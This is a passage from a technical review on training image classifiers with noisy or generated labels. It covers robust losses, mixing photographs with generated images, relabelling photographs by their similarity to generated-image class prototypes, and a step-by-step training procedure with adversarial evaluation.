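This loss approaches cross-entropy as β goes to 0. For larger β, it has a maximum, so a single example whose label the model confidently contradicts can't dominate the average. Jana and Ghosh prove a bound on the effect of uniform label noise. With ten classes, 5 per cent noise and β = 0.5, training on the noisy labels raises the expected loss by at most 0.08, on a scale from 0 to 3. The bound applies to unaltered images and assumes unlimited data.

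The label-noise experiments on rSDNet used small networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10, with 10 to 50 per cent uniform noise. Cross-entropy got steadily worse as the noise increased, while rSDNet with small β and negative λ held up well on all three datasets. On clean CIFAR-10 labels, rSDNet's best accuracy was 67.3 per cent, compared with 67.8 per cent for cross-entropy.

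The evidence on attacks is much weaker. Jana and Ghosh attacked a separate small network on MNIST, trained their classifiers on the resulting images, and tested them on images attacked in the same way. With PGD images, the best rSDNet setting reached 99.6 per cent accuracy, but cross-entropy did about as well. The attacks didn't target the classifier itself, which would be far more dangerous, so these figures aren't robust accuracies in the usual sense. Jana and Ghosh also tested label noise and attacks separately, so their results don't show whether rSDNet can cope with both at once.

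### The share of photographs

The photographs in each batch dilute the wrong labels among the generated images. When the errors are systematic, this can change which label is in the majority. Suppose that 55 per cent of the generated cats seen from behind are labelled "dog". A network trained on these alone will learn to call them dogs. If correctly labelled photographs make up 20 per cent of the cats seen from behind, the wrong label falls to 44 per cent and the correct one becomes the majority.

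Using a larger share of photographs reduces variety, since the network sees the same 50,000 photographs more often. A larger share makes more sense with a poor generator than with a good one. On TinyImageNet, Wang and colleagues used 40 per cent photographs with an EDM trained only on that dataset, and 20 per cent with one trained on all of ImageNet. Gowal and colleagues also got better results with DDPM from a mix than from generated images alone, but this could be because the photographs were better labelled, more realistic, or both.

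### Generated images as a reference

Li, Mao and Matsui start from the opposite assumption, that generated images have more reliable labels than collected ones. They use them to correct the labels of photographs, as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the photographs with their noisy labels.
2. Generate 100 images per class with SDXL-Turbo, a text-to-image model, using prompts such as "A photo of a cat".
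3. Pass the generated images through the classifier and average its internal features for each class. The average serves as a reference point for the class.
4. For each photograph and each class c, combine the similarity to the reference point with the classifier's own probability:

$$S_c=\alpha\,S_c^{\text{sim}}+(1-\alpha)\,S_c^{\text{conf}}$$

5. If the highest score is at least 0.6, relabel the photograph as that class. Otherwise keep the old label.

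They tested this with artificial errors that fall mostly on images resembling another class. When 70 per cent of CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, accuracy rose from 40.3 to 54.1 per cent. In combination with an existing method for noisy labels, accuracy rose from 41.8 to 71.6 per cent. At 35 per cent noise, the method gained only 1.7 points alone and almost nothing in that combination, and two other combinations got slightly worse. On CIFAR-100 with 70 per cent noise, relabelling by similarity alone gave 46.1 per cent accuracy with the threshold and 31.1 per cent without it.

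Li, Mao and Matsui assume that the prompt gives the right label and don't measure how often it does. But their method doesn't need perfect labels. If 5 of the 100 "cat" images showed dogs, the reference point would move only slightly towards "dog". A classifier trained on millions of individual images has no such protection against systematic errors.

Generated labels are likely to be more reliable than collected ones when the collected labels are very poor, the class names are unambiguous, and the generator was trained on other data. Clothing-1M, where about 38 per cent of the labels are wrong, is a plausible case. For CIFAR-10 and EDM, the collected labels are more reliable. The photographs have few label errors, and the generator reproduces those and adds others. Because EDM learned from the CIFAR-10 labels, its images can't serve as an independent check on them.

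### A procedure for training on generated images

1. Set aside some photographs with carefully checked labels for validation. If the training labels of the generator are poor, correct them or repair the generator first.
2. Generate the images, with specific descriptions for ambiguous class names. Audit about 1,000 of them, and record the class that people see in each.
3. If the errors are concentrated in a few classes, change the prompts or the generator for those classes and generate them again. More images from the same source would only repeat the errors.
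4. If the errors are spread more widely, score the images with a classifier that did not supply the labels, preferably one trained on different data. Discard the worst 10 per cent or so, generate replacements, and audit again. A stricter cut needs evidence that it improves robust accuracy.
5. Train with TRADES, label smoothing of 0.1 and 20 to 30 per cent photographs. Try a larger share of photographs if the generator is poor or the audit found systematic errors.
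6. If the noise rate is still above roughly 10 per cent, try loss correction for errors between known classes, or a loss such as α-MAE for random errors. Below that, the possible gain is probably too small to justify the extra tuning.
7. Compare every change with a run that leaves it out, using the same number of images and training steps, and check clean and AutoAttack accuracy for each class. With single runs and the variation that Wang and colleagues report, a difference in robust accuracy of less than about 0.3 points could be chance.
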